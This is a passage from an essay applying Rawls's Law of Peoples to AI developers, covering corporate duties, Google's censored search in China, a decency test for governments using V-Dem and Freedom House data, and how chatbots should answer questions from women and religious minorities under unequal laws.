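The business ethicist Nien-he Hsieh has tried to derive companies' duties directly from Rawls. In *The Obligations of Transnational Corporations* (2004), he argues that companies from rich countries sometimes have a limited duty to assist people in developing countries, although this duty normally falls on governments. According to Tseung, Hsieh thinks companies acquire the duty when governments fail to do their share. Hsieh also adds to Rawls's account a right to protection against arbitrary interference, and he uses this right to derive duties concerning human rights, working conditions and the environment.

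In a later article, Hsieh bases his argument on the harm companies cause. His example is Texaco, which drilled for oil in Ecuador between 1964 and 1990 and dumped untreated, oily water into open pits. Where institutions work, regulators limit such damage and victims can sue. Hsieh thinks a company should help create working institutions in countries that lack them.

Tseung doubts that Rawls could accept either argument. She thinks Rawls would forbid trade that unavoidably harmed a burdened society until that society had better institutions. She also understands assistance as a duty of justice, which only a body that can assign property rights and distribute resources can carry out. If a government neglects this duty, other governments should press it to comply before anyone asks a company to take its place.

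Governments could still give companies particular tasks. Tseung thinks the case is strongest when a society needs a skill for something basic and only one company has it. A drug company would qualify if it were the only one able to make a life-saving medicine, but a maker of electronic voting machines probably would not, because a society can use paper ballots instead.

She says that she is disputing what Rawls's text supports, and that Hsieh's conclusions may still be morally right. For AI, the argument from harm seems sound whether or not Rawls would have accepted it. If a model gives Merova's farmers bad advice about pesticides, they can complain through their assembly and take the developer to court. Farmers in a country without working courts may have nobody to turn to except the developer, so it should give them a way to complain and should correct the advice. In Merova, the developer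 should answer to the existing courts.

### Google's censored search engine in China

Google faced many of these questions when it opened a censored search engine, Google.cn, in January 2006. Google (2010) explained that it had believed the benefits of more information for people in China "outweighed our discomfort in agreeing to censor some results". It had also promised to monitor conditions there and reconsider if it could not achieve its aims.

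Google's Chinese site visibly withheld information from its users. According to the Belfer Center's *Google and Global Ethics*, a search for "Tiananmen Square" on Google's American site returned references to 1989 and pictures of tanks, while the Chinese site returned bland pictures of landmarks.

In January 2010 Google announced that it was no longer willing to censor its search results in China. It had discovered a cyberattack from China and evidence that outsiders were routinely reading the email of dozens of human rights activists. Over the previous year, China had also persistently blocked sites such as Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. In March, Google stopped censoring and redirected its Chinese users to its Hong Kong site. JURIST's *Google stops censoring China search results after legal dispute* (2010) quotes Google's statement that the Chinese government had made clear that self-censorship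 was "a non-negotiable legal requirement".

A decent government could also refuse to negotiate its laws with a foreign company like Google, since Rawls requires it to consult only its own members. The better reason for denying that this law deserved respect is that it kept information from Chinese users, who could hardly object to what had happened in 1989 if they could not find out about it. So we can learn little from the case about how a company should treat a decent people, and more about what it should do under a government that does not respond to dissent.

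Brenkert thinks people in business can be forced to sacrifice one important principle for another. The main example in Brenkert (2009), *Google, Human Rights, and Moral Compromise*, is Google's operations in China. Google helped restrict free expression there, but staying out would have meant giving up whatever good an incomplete search engine could do.

*Google in China* takes a stricter view, concluding from natural law and universal human rights that a responsible company must not help a repressive government censor. Rawls would not let a liberal government rely on a doctrine like natural law in its dealings with other peoples. But a company deciding only its own conduct does not need a justification that everyone could share. Google's founders could refuse to censor on grounds of conscience, as a printer might refuse a job.

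Google defended its entry into China with a prediction that its executives later said had failed. David Drummond, the company's chief legal officer, said in early 2010 that they had hoped to be "a force of openness" in China but that "things have gotten tighter", according to ITPro's *Google*. China might have tightened its controls anyway, so this does not prove that Google made things worse. Google had at least promised to reconsider, but a developer that enters a country on the strength of such a prediction should also say beforehand what would count as failure.

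The Prindle Institute, an American ethics center, considers the argument that Google owed it to its shareholders to return to China. Managers do have duties to investors, but a duty to make them money cannot justify taking part in a wrong, just as it could not justify selling the activists' emails. ITPro suggested that by 2010 shareholders had more reason to worry about the theft of Google's data than to want a presence in China, so leaving may have cost less than it seemed.

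Companies sometimes have an option besides obeying local law or leaving the country. The Belfer Center compares Google with companies in South Africa under apartheid that adopted the Sullivan principles, which required them to desegregate their workplaces and treat employees equally, contrary to South African law. Rawls derives the ban on apartheid from human rights proper, so those companies were not failing to respect a decent people. An AI developer could try something similar, but its local employees might go to prison for it. The Global Network Initiative asks its members to always protect at-risk staff.

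An AI developer in Google's position would have a harder compromise to defend, because a censored search engine leaves pages out, while a chatbot has to write an answer. If someone asks the chatbot about Tiananmen Square and it describes only the architecture, the developer has itself produced the misleading account.

### The duties that carry over

The duty to recognize decent peoples as equals falls on governments, not companies, because a company cannot grant that status. A developer is also not bound by the rule against paying for liberal reform. It may stay out of Merova, criticize Merovan laws in public, and let its model explain those criticisms to any Merovan who asks.

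A private AI company should respect human rights wherever it operates, and the longer list of rights in the Guiding Principles suits it better than Rawls's. It should also not exploit people's dependence on its product to force political changes on a decent society. This second duty is weak for a company that customers can easily replace, but becomes nearly as strict as a government's when hospitals or courts cannot work without the company's model.

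A developer's duty to defer to decent institutions is more doubtful. Rawls thinks a decent people has earned some deference from other governments, but a company that turned down a contract with Merova's schools would wrong nobody. If it accepts, the way Merova made its rules is useful evidence of whether they are fair to the pupils. A rule on religious teaching that the assemblies debated, and that the crown amended after the minorities objected, is more likely to be fair than one a minister in Tolmer wrote alone. The developer has a good reason to follow such a rule, as long as it has heard about the debate from someone other than the ministry.

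## Where the decency threshold would sit for AI behavior

Suppose that in Merova, the imaginary kingdom with the honest ministers, herders may sell land to outsiders only if the herders' assembly agrees. The assembly debated this rule for years, and most herders support it. One herder, who needs money for his daughter's operation, has found a buyer in the next valley, but the assembly has refused. He asks a chatbot whether the rule is fair.

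Rawls gives foreign governments several reasons to leave Merova's land law alone, such as the resentment sanctions would cause and the value of letting a people decide its own future. The herder could agree with all of them and still think the law wrongs him. Rawls allows for this in §11.2, where he says that how peoples treat each other and how they treat their own members are "two different things". A decent society can keep the law between peoples without treating its own members justly as free and equal citizens. So a developer's good reasons for tolerating Merova don't give it a reason to tell Merovans that their laws are just.

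Merova's decency does affect the herder's duties. The assembly heard his case, and Rawls thinks the law of a decent society imposes real duties on its members. But someone can have a duty to obey a rule that treats him unfairly. An honest chatbot could tell the herder that the rule binds him and explain why most of his neighbors want it, without claiming that this makes it fair to him.

### Four kinds of deference

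A developer that promises to respect local norms could mean at least four things. It could refrain from threatening to withdraw its model unless the crown repeals Merova's land rule. Its model could describe the rule accurately. The model could also adopt the rule as a default and advise any herder who wants to raise money to get the assembly's consent before looking for a buyer. Or the developer could help enforce the rule by searching property listings for unauthorized sales and reporting the sellers.

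Toleration most strongly supports leaving the rule alone, because Rawls uses the word to mean something close to non-interference. Merova would not have to be decent to qualify, since Rawls also opposes intervention against rulers who honor human rights but never consult their people. A company's duty not to intervene is narrower than a government's, and mainly forbids it to exploit people's dependence on its product.

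Accurate description does not depend on toleration. A herder under a brutal dictator needs to know what the law says and what happens to people who break it at least as much as a herder in Merova does. An accurate description would also mention that some herders oppose the rule.

The case for defaults is weaker because a default also applies to people who never asked for the local view and may not realize that the model could have answered differently. This hardly matters for norms about how to address an elder or what to bring to a funeral, but it matters a good deal when the user would lose something by following the norm, as the herder would lose his sale. The assembly's debate is some evidence that the rule is reasonable, so the model can start from the rule, as long as it also tells the herder how to appeal and will discuss the case against the rule if he asks.

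Tolerating a society is not a reason to help enforce its laws. A government that declines to punish Merova for its land law has not agreed to catch the people who break it. Many extradition treaties, for example, let a country refuse to hand someone over for conduct that its own law permits, and the two countries can remain on excellent terms afterward. A developer may still help enforce a Merovan law, but its reason would have to be that the law is good, or at least harmless.

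### A test in two stages

These distinctions suggest a two-stage test that a developer could apply when a government asks it to change a model. The developer would first check whether the society is decent by Rawls's criteria (the society test), then whether the requested behavior would breach one of his urgent human rights or block consultation (the request test). A model blocks consultation if it keeps people from learning how to object, stops their objections from reaching officials, or falsely makes it look as if officials considered an objection.

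The society test determines how much weight a request gets just because a government made it. In a decent society, a rule's adoption through the proper procedure is a reason to build it into the model's defaults. In other societies, a request should be judged only on the arguments for it, which can still be good, as with a sensible traffic law signed by a tyrant. A request that fails the request test should be refused in any society, because officials of a decent society can also make indecent requests.

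Suppose Merova's land ministry makes three requests. It wants the model to mention the assembly whenever a herder asks about selling land, which the developer can accept as a default. It also wants the model to check the public land register for sales that lack the assembly's consent. The developer may help with this but does not have to, since the check breaches no urgent right and stops nobody from complaining. Finally, the ministry wants the model to read herders' private messages for signs of secret deals. The developer should refuse, since privacy is protected by one of the articles of the Universal Declaration that Rawls counts as human rights proper.

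Finally, the ministry asks for a system that answers herders' complaints politely before any official has read them. This would violate none of Rawls's urgent rights, but it is how the ministers of Tolmer treat their herders. The system would turn Merova's consultation into a pretense, so the developer should refuse even though Merova is decent.

If Tolmer had made the first of these requests, the developer would have had no debate in a real assembly to rely on. The developer's model could tell herders about the rule and the penalty for breaking it, but should not recommend the rule as the settled view of their community.

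### Singapore, Oman and other candidates

To apply the society test to real countries, Förster reduced Rawls's criteria to two that she could measure: some form of political participation, and respect for rights to life, liberty, property and formal equality. Regular access to the ruler could count as participation. She excluded democracies, unstable regimes and countries that denied any of these rights outright, which left nine candidates. Qatar and Singapore met her standard, as did Oman, with some deficits. But her data cover 2000 to 2009, so they are weak evidence of how these governments behave now.

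More recent figures come from the V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026*, which rates 179 countries for 2025. Its overall index of liberal democracy is a poor test of decency, because a decent society without national elections would score badly however well it treated people. Two other indices in the report are more useful. The liberal component covers civil rights, equality before the law, and the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive. The deliberative component covers how widely leaders consult, whether they give reasons for their decisions, and whether they appeal to the common good. On both, higher scores are better, up to a maximum of 1.

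| Country | Liberal component | Deliberative component | Rank for liberal democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 0.77 | 0.75 | 87 |
| Jordan | 0.76 | 0.74 | 102 |
| Morocco | 0.72 | 0.81 | 107 |
| Oman | 0.44 | 0.21 | 125 |
| Kuwait | 0.43 | 0.60 | 129 |
| Qatar | 0.35 | 0.47 | 151 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.26 | 0.29 | 155 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.18 | 0.28 | 167 |
| United States, for comparison | 0.75 | 0.61 | 51 |

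Singapore now looks the most decent of Förster's three countries. One party has held a parliamentary majority since 1959, and Förster found that the government used lawsuits to silence critics and tightly controlled protest. Rawls does not require parties to take turns in power, and his list of urgent rights does not include free expression, so Singapore would probably pass the society test. The lawsuits still count against it, because a minister who sues a critic has not answered the criticism on its merits.

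Oman would probably not meet the decency threshold. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2024* describes its elected Consultative Council as an advisory body with no power to legislate. That alone would not disqualify Oman, since Rawls lets rulers make the final decision after consultation. Its treatment of dissenters is a bigger problem. The BTI Project reports that Oman arrested and imprisoned people in 2023 and 2024 for protesting against government corruption and calling for reform. According to *The State of the World's Human Rights; Oman 2025*, a new law lets the authorities revoke the citizenship of people who criticize the sultan or the state. Article 15 of the Universal Declaration, which Rawls counts among human rights proper, forbids arbitrarily depriving anyone of their nationality.

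Oman's record on religious freedom is also uncertain. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2025* reports that in June 2024 the authorities arrested several citizens who had followed the religious calendar used in Mecca rather than the official one, and charged them with inciting sectarian strife. Rawls permits a state religion but not persecution. One set of arrests does not prove persecution, but a developer would want to know what happened to the people arrested.

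Saudi Arabia is a much easier case than Oman. Freedom House gives Oman 18 points out of 60 for civil liberties in *Oman* (2026) and gives Saudi Arabia 8, according to Sanad's *Freedom House*, a summary of the 2026 ratings. Saudi authorities also treat dissent as a crime and rely on extensive surveillance, according to the same summary. The United Arab Emirates scores only slightly higher than Saudi Arabia on V-Dem's liberal component. Given these figures, OpenAI could not defend a chatbot that followed the Emirati monarchy's political line as a way of respecting a decent people.

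Jordan and Morocco, both Muslim monarchies, look more like Rawls's Kazanistan than any of the Gulf states. Neither was among the three countries Förster identified. Before calling either decent, a developer would have to check each urgent right separately, because a good average can hide torture or the persecution of a small group.

### What the scores cannot settle

V-Dem's scores are estimates that draw on the judgment of more than 4,200 experts, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented*. The scores have margins of error, which are wide for the deliberative component. Oman scores lower on it than Saudi Arabia, but by less than the uncertainty in either score. Freedom House's verdicts are also rough. In 2025 it wrote that Oman restricted "virtually all" political rights and civil liberties, and in 2026 that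 it restricted "many", but Oman's total was 24 out of 100 both times.

The choice of index can also change the result. V-Dem has a third measure, the participatory component, which includes whether governments consult civil society organizations. Oman scores 0.37 on it and Singapore 0.14, the reverse of their order on deliberation. Libya scores 0.84 on deliberation, well above the United States, but 0.28 on the liberal component. A developer that used only the deliberative score would rank Libya's government among the more decent in the world.

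The scores also have no set threshold for decency. This matters for Kuwait, which Förster excluded because of reports that its police abused detainees. On the 2025 figures, Kuwait matches Oman on the liberal component and scores much higher on consultation. Anyone who still counted Oman as decent would have difficulty explaining why Kuwait was not.

No index can settle whether foreign workers count when judging a society's decency. When Förster studied Qatar, only about 225,000 of its 1.8 million residents were citizens, and foreign employees needed their employer's consent to leave the country. A similar sponsorship system still traps foreign domestic workers in Oman. Rawls's list of human rights includes freedom from serfdom and forced occupation. In §8.2 he says that a decent society secures human rights for "all members of the people", which might exclude a foreign maid, but in §10.3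 he says that these rights bind every society. The second passage seems the better guide for an AI developer, since the maid may well be one of the developer's users.

### Rulers who do not consult

Several of the Gulf monarchies may be what Rawls calls benevolent absolutisms. They fail the society test because their rulers do not consult the people. In §13.2 Rawls still gives them the right to defend themselves against invasion, as he does any peaceful society that honors human rights. A developer should not try to change their institutions and should describe their laws accurately, as it would in Merova.

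Defaults are harder to settle. A ruler who consults nobody cannot speak for the population on what a good answer looks like, so his request carries no special weight. But the people he rules still have their own customs about hospitality, mourning and the care of parents. A developer can learn these from users, local writers and community groups, and build them into its model without the ministry's approval. A government that fails the society test loses its authority over the model's defaults, but the developer should still adapt them to local customs rather than use the ones it would choose for California.

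The request test is also hard to apply where there is no consultation procedure for a model to block. If the developer applied the test literally, a ruler could escape half of it by abolishing the assemblies. The test would work better if it protected whatever people use instead, such as petitions, letters to officials or a public audience with the ruler. A model would then fail if it refused to help a villager write to the sultan about a broken well, whatever the constitution said.

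Rawls is also unclear about when rights violations turn this type of society into an outlaw state. It can apparently violate a few human rights and still qualify, but a footnote to §13.1 classes a peaceful state whose policy violates the rights of certain minorities as an outlaw state. A monarchy that treats nearly everyone well but abuses one small sect could fit either description. A developer must refuse to help with the abuse in either case, so the label matters less than what the developer is asked to do.

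### Three places to put the threshold

So far the request test has used Rawls's urgent rights. A developer could instead use the whole Universal Declaration, or require the full equality that citizens of a liberal democracy are supposed to have. The choice would affect requests like these:

| A government asks the model to | Rawls's urgent rights | Universal Declaration | Full liberal equality |
|---|---|---|---|
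| Match debtors with employers whom they may not leave | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Set lower pay for foreign nurses than for local nurses who do the same work | May help | Refuse | Refuse |
| Reject every application to register an independent trade union | May help, unless this blocks consultation | Refuse | Refuse |
| Draft a law that gives public money only to the official church | May help | Depends on interpretation | Refuse |

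The shortest list of rights has the best claim to be acceptable everywhere, but Rawls kept his list short with foreign intervention in mind. A developer that refuses to write the nurses' pay scale is not intervening in another society, so it needs a standard for what it may do with its own product.

The Declaration fits that purpose better. Most governments at least profess to accept it, and the usual standards for business refer to it. Gabriel notes that writers have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. This does not mean that every tradition supports every article. Saudi Arabia was one of eight countries that abstained when the United Nations adopted the Declaration in 1948.

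This standard would still allow some work in countries without elections, even though Article 21 requires them, because the request test applies to what the model does. A model can help an absolute monarchy schedule vaccinations without violating anyone's right to vote, but it would help violate that right by drafting a decree that cancels an election.

The Declaration would be a bad choice for the society test, however. No society without elections could pass, so "decent" would mean little more than "democratic", and Rawls's reasons for respecting other ways of consulting people would no longer apply. The society test should therefore use Rawls's urgent rights, since a demanding standard there would deny standing to an entire people, while the test of the developer's own conduct should use the Declaration.

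Merova's ministers might find the developer's refusal insulting and ask why it calls their kingdom decent but will not help them apply a law that a decent kingdom may have. The developer could answer, as a country does when it refuses an extradition, that it respects Merova's right to make the law but will not carry it out. That answer is reasonable only if the refusal stays narrow. Withdrawing the whole model from Merova's clinics over one objectionable pay scale would effectively be a sanction.

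Full liberal equality is the most attractive standard from the herder's point of view, since under it he would never have to accept less than an equal citizen has. Its main problem as a threshold is that liberals disagree about what it requires. Rawls points out in §11.2 that some liberal societies are far more egalitarian than others. Britain bars Catholics from the throne, so a model following a strict version would refuse to help with paperwork for a British coronation. A developer would have to choose one version of liberalism and apply it to everybody, including liberals who disagree with it.

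Gabriel distinguishes between a minimalist aim for AI, avoiding unsafe outcomes and staying within some plausible account of human values, and a maximalist aim, following the best account. A decency threshold is part of the minimalist aim. Liberal equality can still influence how a model answers when someone asks for an opinion or for the arguments against a law, because answering does not require the developer to refuse anything to anyone.

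*Decolonial AI Alignment* (Varshney, 2023) objects to high universal standards of any kind. On this view, a powerful company behaves like a colonial power when it treats its own Western ethics as correct for everyone and leaves no room for other moral traditions. Varshney wants developers to release models that communities can adapt for themselves. He gives the example of Jacaranda Health, which further trained Meta's Llama 2 on 322 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Kiswahili for use in a maternal health service in East Africa.

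This is a strong argument against making full liberal equality the threshold. It is weaker against using the Declaration as the threshold, because nothing in Jacaranda's project required the model to help violate anyone's rights. The argument also assumes that somebody can speak for the community. Varshney draws on Hinduism as a tradition in which people openly contradict the scriptures and one another. A model faithful to such a tradition would have to include its dissenters, so a ministry that asked for one official version would not be asking for a faithful model.

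### Who should judge, and what mistakes would cost

A developer that hopes for investment from Abu Dhabi should not decide whether the United Arab Emirates is decent. The developer's home government is not obviously a better judge, since it has alliances to protect and may have democratic failings of its own. According to the V-Dem Institute, the United States fell from 20th to 51st place for liberal democracy in a single year. Because countries can change this quickly, whoever applies the society test should repeat it every year.

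In §13.3 Rawls suggests that liberal and decent peoples could set up a common forum, inside or outside the United Nations, to state their shared opinion of other regimes. Förster thinks such a body could have more legitimacy than a league of democracies, because it could draw members from every part of the world. It would also avoid a weakness of the United Nations, where governments that violate human rights take part in decisions about them. A verdict from Jordan and Norway together would be harder for Oman to dismiss as Western prejudice than one from a company in San Francisco.

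No such forum exists, and someone would first have to decide which countries were decent enough to found it. For now, an independent panel could apply the society test, using published data and evidence from people in the country, including members of minorities and foreign workers. The developer would have to apply the request test, because only it knows in detail what its model will do. It should publish its decisions with reasons, so that a government or a user can challenge them.

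The panel will sometimes be wrong. If it calls Tolmer decent, the model may recommend the royal water law to herders as the considered judgment of their own community. Thousands might hear the same thing in private conversations, and few could find out that the assembly's debate was a sham. If it calls Merova indecent, Merovans get a model that ignores rules they made for good reasons, and they may fairly resent a foreign company that thinks it understands their valley better than they do.

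Whether it is worse to wrongly treat a government as decent or to wrongly treat it as indecent depends on what the model does with that judgment. A bad default is fairly easy to correct if the model will readily give another view, so in doubtful cases a developer can lean toward local norms on questions that matter little to users. Mistakes in enforcement are much harder to undo. A ministry that the developer wrongly refuses can usually assign the work to its own clerks, but an Omani who loses his citizenship because a model flagged his letters may never get it back. A developer that is unsure whether a government is decent should therefore refuse to help punish people, even if it follows local custom in everything else.

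## Women, religious minorities and a model's default answers

A model that follows local custom does little harm when the custom concerns funerals or forms of address, but it can do great harm when the custom, or the law behind it, ranks the user below her brother or her neighbor. She may be asking the model because she wants to know whether she has to accept that ranking.

### What Rawls permits and forbids

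A decent society may reserve its high offices for one religion, but it may not persecute the others. Rawls makes his firmest statement about women in §15.3, where he discusses aid to burdened societies. He says that a religion cannot justify intolerance of other religions by claiming it needs the intolerance to survive, and he applies the same rule to the subjection of women. In his view, liberal peoples may therefore make women's human rights a condition of aid without improperly undermining the recipient's religion or culture.

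The same passage strengthens the consultation procedure. Rawls only suggests in §9.2 that women make up a majority of the bodies that represent them, but he requires it in §15.3. A council of male elders could not represent a village's wives, however conscientious the elders were.

Rawls also thinks that equality for women is good policy. By his account, the Indian state of Kerala enabled women in the late 1970s to take part in politics, get an education and manage property, and its birth rate fell from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991. China's rate fell from 2.8 to 2.0 over the same years, under harsh limits on family size. Rawls recommends Kerala's measures to burdened societies, but he doesn't include women's equal right to vote in his list of human rights.

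The list is also unclear about laws that give women fewer rights than men in other areas. Article 2 of the Universal Declaration forbids distinctions of sex or religion in all the rights that follow it. Rawls does not mention this article, but Cuffaro thinks he would want it to apply to Articles 3 to 18, which he counts as human rights proper. On that reading, a law that lets men travel freely but requires women to ask permission violates freedom of movement. The reading cannot be right about religion, since Rawls explicitly allows unequal liberty of conscience, but he makes no similar exception for women's freedom of movement.

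Neither Rawls's list nor Article 2 mentions sexual orientation, although the article's list of forbidden distinctions ends with "other status". A gay man has the same rights as anyone else against murder, torture and arbitrary arrest. He could also appeal to the right to privacy if the state jailed him for a relationship conducted at home. He would find it much harder to use Rawls's list against a law that kept him out of a profession.

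### Nussbaum on persons and groups

In *Women and the Law of Peoples*, Nussbaum (2002) uses women's inequality to test Rawls's principle of toleration. She objects that liberals would have to treat the same practices differently depending on whether the community is an independent nation or a state within one.

If a province of a liberal federation allowed only men to vote for governor, the federal courts would strike down the rule. Suppose the province then left the federation peacefully, restored the rule, and set up a consultation procedure that met Rawls's criteria. Liberals would now have to respect its government as an equal, even though they would have overturned the same voting law a year earlier.

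Macedo replies to Nussbaum that only political communities take on tasks such as taxing and defending their members. That explains why people in the new country might value their independence, but not why a woman there should have a weaker claim to vote than she had before.

In her lecture *Beyond the Social Contract*, Nussbaum (2003) traces the problem to a change in what Rawls asks liberals to respect. Toleration within a liberal society means respecting persons and their ideas of a good life, but between societies it means respecting groups. Women's entitlements then depend on "the dominant group in their vicinity", whether or not they like that group. She says a people can win respect even if its men and women have unequal voting rights, property rights and religious freedom.

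Nussbaum is clearly right about votes, because Rawls does not require a decent society to give each citizen one. Her claim about property is less certain. Rawls's list of human rights includes personal property, and the footnote she cites for the whole claim concerns religious privileges rather than differences between men and women.

She also finds that Rawls forgets his own argument that a liberal society's basic institutions must be just, partly because they shape people's lives from birth and few people can escape them. The same reasoning applies to a girl born in Kazanistan, his imagined Muslim society, who has no more choice about its institutions.

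Nussbaum separates justifying a standard from enforcing it. Liberals can argue publicly that women everywhere are entitled to equal treatment, and still think it wrong to impose this by war, or perhaps even by economic sanctions, on a state that meets minimal conditions of legitimacy. Her reason is partly moral. She takes from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius the idea that people exercise their autonomy when they make laws together, and thinks outsiders should respect this even if the laws are not fully justified.

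In practice this brings her fairly close to Rawls, who also permits criticism and opposes sanctions against decent peoples. They still disagree about which rights belong to everyone. Her distinction is useful for a chatbot, which can explain why a woman's claim to equal treatment is justified without trying to bring down the government that rejects it.

Martha Nussbaum's own theory, the capabilities approach, starts from what people are actually able to do and be. Its political goal is to give people opportunities, which they may use or not. So a model that told a woman how to apply for a passport by herself would have met this goal even if she decided to ask her father anyway.

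### Okin on who speaks for women

In her 2001 talk *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the Stanford political theorist Okin considered religious and cultural groups that claim the right to run their own family law. She argued that anyone who claims rights for a group must make sure its women have been heard, not only its elders or men.

In one of Okin's examples, a successful lawyer in India divorced his wife after forty years of marriage and five children, leaving her with no income at 73. As Okin describes it, Muslim law let him divorce her whenever he liked and required him to support her for only a few months. The Supreme Court used a general law against making people destitute to order him to support her. Many Muslims protested against a court interpreting their religious law, and in 1986 the government passed a law that overturned the judgment.

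In Israel, Orthodox law governs divorce for all Jews, including secular ones. A wife whose husband refuses to give her a bill of divorce cannot remarry, and some husbands demand money for it. India and Israel both hold competitive elections, so a developer cannot assume that these questions arise only in undemocratic countries.

Unequal divorce laws also affect couples who stay together. Okin borrows from the economist Albert Hirschman the idea that people who can leave more easily have more influence while they stay. A wife whom divorce would ruin has little power to insist on taking a job. Rawls's consultation procedure has the same problem, even if most members of the representative body are women, because a woman who sits on it may depend on a husband who disagrees with her.

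Okin also cites Joe Paul, a lawyer at Hastings Law School, who found that when countries give cultural reasons for exemptions from treaties, those reasons are more likely to be accepted if they concern the unequal treatment of women than if they concern other matters, such as racial discrimination or whaling. Several countries refused to accept the part of the United Nations convention on discrimination against women that requires equal rights in marriage and divorce. Okin's 2001 list of them includes Jordan and Morocco, which otherwise look fairly similar to Kazanistan. A judgment that they are decent should therefore consider their current family law as well as their scores for good government.

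A developer can use the comparison with race to check its model. If the model advises women to accept a rule that ranks people by sex, but would not advise anyone to accept a similar rule based on race, the developer should ask why.

Okin thinks that groups seeking official recognition should first have to give women basic equality. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, calls such a demand "impractical, dangerous, and counterproductive". He describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show boys at school how they wanted to be treated. Many French feminists saw only subordination. Parekh's example is a good reason for a model not to assume that a veiled woman wants someone to rescue her. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a wife who cannot get a divorce, because she has not chosen to stay married.

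Okin notes that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights mainly protects people against the state, but the men who attack women are often their husbands, boyfriends or fathers. Card (2014), in *Challenges of Global and Local Misogyny*, argues that even well-ordered societies contain "outlaw environments" for women, in which any commitment to justice for them is absent or ineffective. One of her examples is Francine Hughes, who killed her sleeping former husband in Michigan in 1977 after he had beaten her for years and the police had failed to protect her. A chatbot that automatically tells a frightened woman to call the police may be giving bad advice, even in a liberal country.

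Card explains that Rawls's original position once represented people through heads of families, and that Rawls changed this after Okin objected that it hid injustice within the family. In the Law of Peoples, only their people's representative speaks for women, which can hide injustice in much the same way.

### Buchanan's charge and the best reply

Macedo quotes Allen Buchanan's complaint that Rawls, by focusing on peoples, "gives short shrift to dissenting individuals and minorities". Cuffaro sets out some of Buchanan's reasons, including that a society can take everyone's good into account and still give some people's good very little weight. For example, judges might sincerely consider a widow's interest in keeping her house but always find that her brother-in-law's claim matters more, leaving her homeless.

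Cuffaro replies that rational representatives would not accept serious inequality if they did not know whom they represented. This is a good answer for a liberal society, but Rawls does not use the original position inside a decent society, so nobody there has to choose the inheritance law without knowing whether they will be the widow or the brother-in-law.

Macedo has a better reply, that critics such as Nussbaum and Buchanan underestimate how much Rawls demands of a decent people, whose rulers must honor a short list of rights and also answer dissenters and minorities. If widows could state their own case, the judges would have to explain why the widows always lost, and would probably find that hard to do year after year. Macedo adds that women with adequate opportunities to speak may not be eager for outsiders to intervene.

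His reply works well for a society in which women really have those opportunities. He grants that we have reason to worry about locally negotiated change where men and women are unequal, and Okin's point about divorce shows why. A developer should therefore give weight to a local rule about women only with good evidence that women helped to shape it. Even then, the woman using the model may disagree with the other women.

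### Three ways to answer four requests

Suppose a country's law ranks men above women and the official religion above all others. The developer of a chatbot used there could train it to answer requests for help according to liberal principles, to present the law as right, or to state the law and the user's options.

| Request | Liberal default | Deferential default | Law and options |
|---|---|---|---|
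| A woman asks whether she needs a guardian's consent to travel | Adults may travel freely | Yes, and she should respect his decision | When she needs consent, and who else can give it |
| A convert asks about the penalties for apostasy | Everyone may change religion | The penalties, and advice to return to the faith | The penalties, what starts a case, and how to avoid one |
| A member of an unrecognized sect asks how to worship safely | Worship openly and report any harassment | Join a recognized congregation | Which gatherings are legal, and what puts people at risk |
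| An employer asks for a job notice restricted to men | A refusal | The notice he asked for | Whether the law requires the restriction, and a notice open to everyone if it does not |

### Travel with a guardian's consent

Suppose a woman under thirty needs her guardian's consent to get a passport, but not to board a plane once she has one. If he refuses without good reason, a judge can consent instead. A woman of twenty-six who hears only that adults may travel freely might buy a ticket she cannot use. The deferential answer gets the law roughly right but omits that she can ask a judge for consent if her guardian unreasonably refuses.

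The third answer covers the judge. It should also cover whether the court will notify her father when she applies. If he is violent, this may be the most important fact in the answer, and the model should suggest that she talk to a lawyer or a shelter before filing anything. Card points out that many women who resist traditional expectations about marriage are at risk of "honor killings".

If freedom of movement belongs equally to women and men, the consent rule violates human rights as Rawls defines them, and the developer has no reason to present it as fair. The model doesn't have to begin with this criticism, because someone packing for a conference mainly wants to know about the passport. If she asks whether the law is just, the model can give her the case against it and the reasons her neighbors might give for supporting it.

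Her brother may use the same chatbot. The model can hardly avoid explaining a public law to him, but it should refuse to work out which flight she has booked or to write to the border police for him.

### Penalties for leaving a religion

A wrong answer could be fatal for the convert. Suppose the criminal code does not mention apostasy, but religious courts can dissolve a convert's marriage and take away his children if a relative complains. The liberal answer, that he is free to change his religion, is correct as a statement of his human rights under Article 18 of the Universal Declaration. But it would be dangerously misleading if he took it to describe what the courts will do.

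A useful answer would cover criminal penalties separately from family and property law, and include what usually starts a case, such as a public declaration or a request to change the religion on an identity card. It would also include how certain the model is, because judges' rulings may differ greatly from the written law. The user could then decide whether to keep his beliefs private, see a lawyer or leave the country. Unlike a member of a minority in Kazanistan, he might well qualify for asylum, because his government persecutes people for their religion.

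By Rawls's standards, a state that jails people for converting is not decent. Taking away a convert's children is also hard to reconcile with letting him practice his religion "in peace and without fear". A deferential model would urge him to return to a faith he can leave only at great risk.

When a user asks about the law on religious conversion, the conversation itself may be evidence against him. The model can explain the law without asking whether he has converted, and should warn him not to give details he would not want the authorities to read. The developer should also avoid keeping a record of the conversation.

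### Worship without official recognition

Suppose only recognized religions may hold services, though anyone may pray at home with family. Rawls lets a state give its official religion privileges, which might include public buildings. But an unrecognized sect probably has no representative body, so its members cannot easily use the consultation procedure to complain about their treatment.

The liberal answer depends on the police protecting worshippers, but they might raid the next service. The deferential answer is to practice a different religion, which isn't what the user asked about. He needs to know how many guests may join a family's prayers, and whether photographs of a meeting could get people into trouble. He should also know whether an application for recognition must include a list of members, since officials could use that list against them.

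If the law forbids a sect's prayers even at home, a member of the sect has no legal way to worship. Such a ban is plainly persecution, so respect for decent institutions gives the developer no reason to refuse him safety advice.

A police informer could ask the same question. General advice, such as keeping meetings small, helps worshippers much more than it helps the police, who presumably know it already. The model should not identify meeting places or explain how to recognize the sect's members.

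### A job notice for men only

The employer's case is different because the people who would lose from the restriction are not part of the conversation. An answer based only on his options would leave out the women who might want the job.

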